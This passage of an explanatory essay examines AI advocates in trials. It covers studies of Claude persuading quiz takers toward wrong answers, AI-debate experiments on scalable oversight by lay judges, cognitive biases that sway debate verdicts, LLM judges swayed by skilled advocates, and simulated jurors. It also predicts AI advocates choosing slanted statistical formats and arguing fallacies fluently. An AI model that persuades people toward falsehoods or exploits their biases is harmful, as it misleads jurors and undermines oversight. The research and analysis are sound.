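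Claude's lead also shrank, from about 13 percentage points on the first question to about 4 on the last. Quiz takers became less willing to follow it when it argued for wrong answers, while the human persuaders did not become less persuasive. After quiz takers confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed 61% of its later advice, down from 73%. An AI advocate could lose jurors' trust in the same way, but only if they notice that it is wrong.

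If an adviser like Claude is right half the time, people who listen to it will get about 69% of questions right (the average of 82% when it is right and 55% when it is wrong), which is no better than working alone. Unlike people with a single adviser, however, jurors hear from both sides.

### Lay judges and two AI debaters

AI safety researchers have studied a set-up that resembles a trial, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person without expertise decides between them. The researchers want to know whether people could use such debates to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

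Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known topics in science and technology. Both compared a debate with a single AI adviser who argued for one answer, right or wrong:

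| Correct answers | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% | 58% | 51% | 49% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, only 49% of people who started with the correct answer still gave it after the adviser argued against it. These results are good evidence for letting both sides speak, as trials do.

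The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges began below 50%, so their accuracy would have risen to 50% even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 people, which is too small to show that 58% is better than guessing. Even after hearing both sides, about four in ten judges chose the wrong answer.

Style can also affect who wins. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people read AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In most versions, one side used jargon, longer arguments, logical fallacies or a technique that gives extra weight to early information. Across all four styles, this moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it accused the right suspect. The effect of each style on its own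 could be due to chance. The researchers kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical use of jargon might have less effect.

People were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct suspect spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, and the speaking order in each never changed, so the two stories in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier.

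Readers who correctly identified which side's style was slanted chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the slant may have made them less susceptible to it. However, they were asked about slant after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

### Predictions about AI advocates

An AI advocate can produce reports, exhibits and alternative theories at very little cost. If courts admit more material as a result, jurors will probably remember a smaller share of what matters and find it harder to keep parties and claims apart, as they did in the mock trials with several plaintiffs. Opponents would also struggle to rebut it all. If one side makes 22 claims and seven are false, an opponent with time to answer five at random will catch only one or two of the false ones on average. Judges can prevent some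 of this by limiting the time each side has.

Researchers could test this prediction by having AI and human teams prepare the same case with several plaintiffs, under the same time limits. The prediction would be wrong if jurors who saw the AI-prepared case matched awards to injuries as well as jurors who saw the human-prepared case.

AI advocates will probably also choose the statistical format that helps their side. A prosecutor's system could give the chance that "the suspect" would match by coincidence, while the defence's system could give the number of people in the city who would match. Both statements can be accurate, so fact-checking would not expose the tactic. Human lawyers can already do this, but an AI advocate could do it for every number in a long trial.

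The tactic might not work against an opponent who restates the number. But in Thompson and Schumann's murder case, students read both sides' arguments and the order still affected their final estimates. The prediction would be wrong if AI advocates for both sides chose the same format, or if jurors who heard both formats gave the match the same weight as jurors who heard a neutral explanation.

Fallacies may become more persuasive when an AI advocate argues them fluently. In the same murder case, a short, plain argument persuaded most students to accept the defence attorney's fallacy. Language models can add worked examples, answer obvious objections and sound certain. In the quiz experiment, Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders, and this statistically accounted for part of its advantage.

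The direct evidence is limited. In the detective debates, fallacies moved verdicts by an estimated 7 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point loss to an 18-point gain. The opposing advocate can also explain an error just as fluently. Researchers could test the prediction by having lawyers and AI systems each argue the prosecutor's fallacy, with and without an AI-written rebuttal. If the AI version persuaded no more jurors than the lawyers' version, or if the rebuttal removed the difference, the prediction would be wrong for trials in which both sides have AI help.

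Deliberation should help less as the material gets harder, because fewer jurors will be able to check an answer. If 1% of people can spot a flaw in a statistical model, a randomly chosen jury of twelve has an 11% chance of including one of them. The Delaware mock trial suggests that one such juror may not be enough, since correct answers often failed to spread among jurors.

Carro and colleagues found something similar after AI debates. Groups of two to four people discussed the debate for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy stayed at about 63%. A vote without discussion, with more weight for confident judges, was 65% accurate. But voting helps only if most people tend to be right. If seven judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right 71% of the time, but that falls to 29% if a misleading argument reduces each judge's accuracy to 40%.

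This last prediction would be wrong if discussion regularly helped juries answer questions that none of their members could answer at first. To test this, researchers would need a comparison group that answered the questions twice without discussion.

### How AI could help jurors

The same abilities could make evidence easier to understand. A truthful Claude raised quiz scores by 12 percentage points, which suggests people can learn from a model that argues for the right answer. The 18-minute DNA tutorial taught jurors much less about the random-match probability than about DNA itself. An AI system could write a version that spends longer on that probability, uses the figures from the case and tests whether jurors can apply them. It could also prepare an updating chart for each piece of evidence.

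AI could also narrow the gap between rich and poor parties. A defendant who cannot afford an expert might use AI to find the flaw in a laboratory report, or to prepare questions for cross-examination while the witness is still on the stand. Opposing experts have so far tended to make jurors doubt good and bad research alike, but a rebuttal that explained the specific flaw might do better. The debate experiments support giving both sides this help. If only one side has it, the trial is more like the experiments with a single adviser.

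Jurors cannot ask a chatbot themselves. National Law Review treats jurors' use of AI as misconduct and advises lawyers to ask for explicit instructions about it. A tutorial would therefore have to come through the court, with both sides able to check it for errors and slanted wording. It is unclear how jurors would react to AI as its source. Mock jurors trusted an expert less for using AI, but Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that people are more open to opposing political views when they think AI is presenting them, partly because they assume it isn't trying to persuade them.

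The hopeful forecast is as testable as the others. It would be wrong if AI tutorials and rebuttals made jurors more confident, or more sceptical of everything, but no better at telling strong evidence from weak.

### AI judges

Some people propose using language models to help judges or to decide cases in their place. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether a skilled advocate can sway such a system. They had four models of differing ability write arguments for each side of 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. They then gave pairs of opposing arguments to 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model with different settings.

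Each advocate argued randomly assigned sides, so if skill made no difference, each should have won about half the time. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Some of this advantage is appropriate, because a judge should respond to a better argument and either outcome was defensible in these close cases. But with some AI judges, the choice of advocate could decide most close cases.

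AI judges may resist other influences better than people do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy had influenced the human judges.

### Simulated jurors

Testing AI advocates on real people is slow, so researchers and lawyers might prefer to use simulated jurors. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, tested how realistic simulated jurors are. Hundreds of people rated how incriminating four pieces of evidence were on a scale from 0 to 10. Three language models then rated the same evidence while playing jurors who matched the participants in sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education.

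| | Average size of error | Average direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.52 | Not given here |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.93 | 0.81 too high |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.36 | 2.34 too low |

Harrington and Stillwell compare these errors with 2.03, the average distance between a human juror's rating and the human average. This is a demanding standard, because two randomly chosen human jurors would differ by about 2.9 points if the ratings roughly follow a bell curve. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence against the simulations, because a lawyer who relied on Claude's ratings would greatly underestimate how damaging real people found the evidence. Some models were also less accurate for poorer, less educated or ethnic minority jurors.

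Other comparisons are mixed. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that simulated jurors hold on to early impressions, as human jurors do. UNC's *ai jury finds teen not guilty* (2025) describes a mock trial in which three chatbots acquitted a teenager, though a human judge had convicted the defendant in the case it was based on. One case cannot show whether the chatbots were more lenient or the judge was mistaken.

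Simulated jurors may improve, since Harrington and Stillwell made another model's ratings considerably more accurate by training it on their human jurors' answers. An AI advocate could then write many closing speeches and keep the one that simulated jurors rated most convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues tried something similar in their political chats, where a model predicted people's reactions to at least 12 possible replies and chose the best. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the open models they tested, but only 0.6 points to that of the leading commercial ones.
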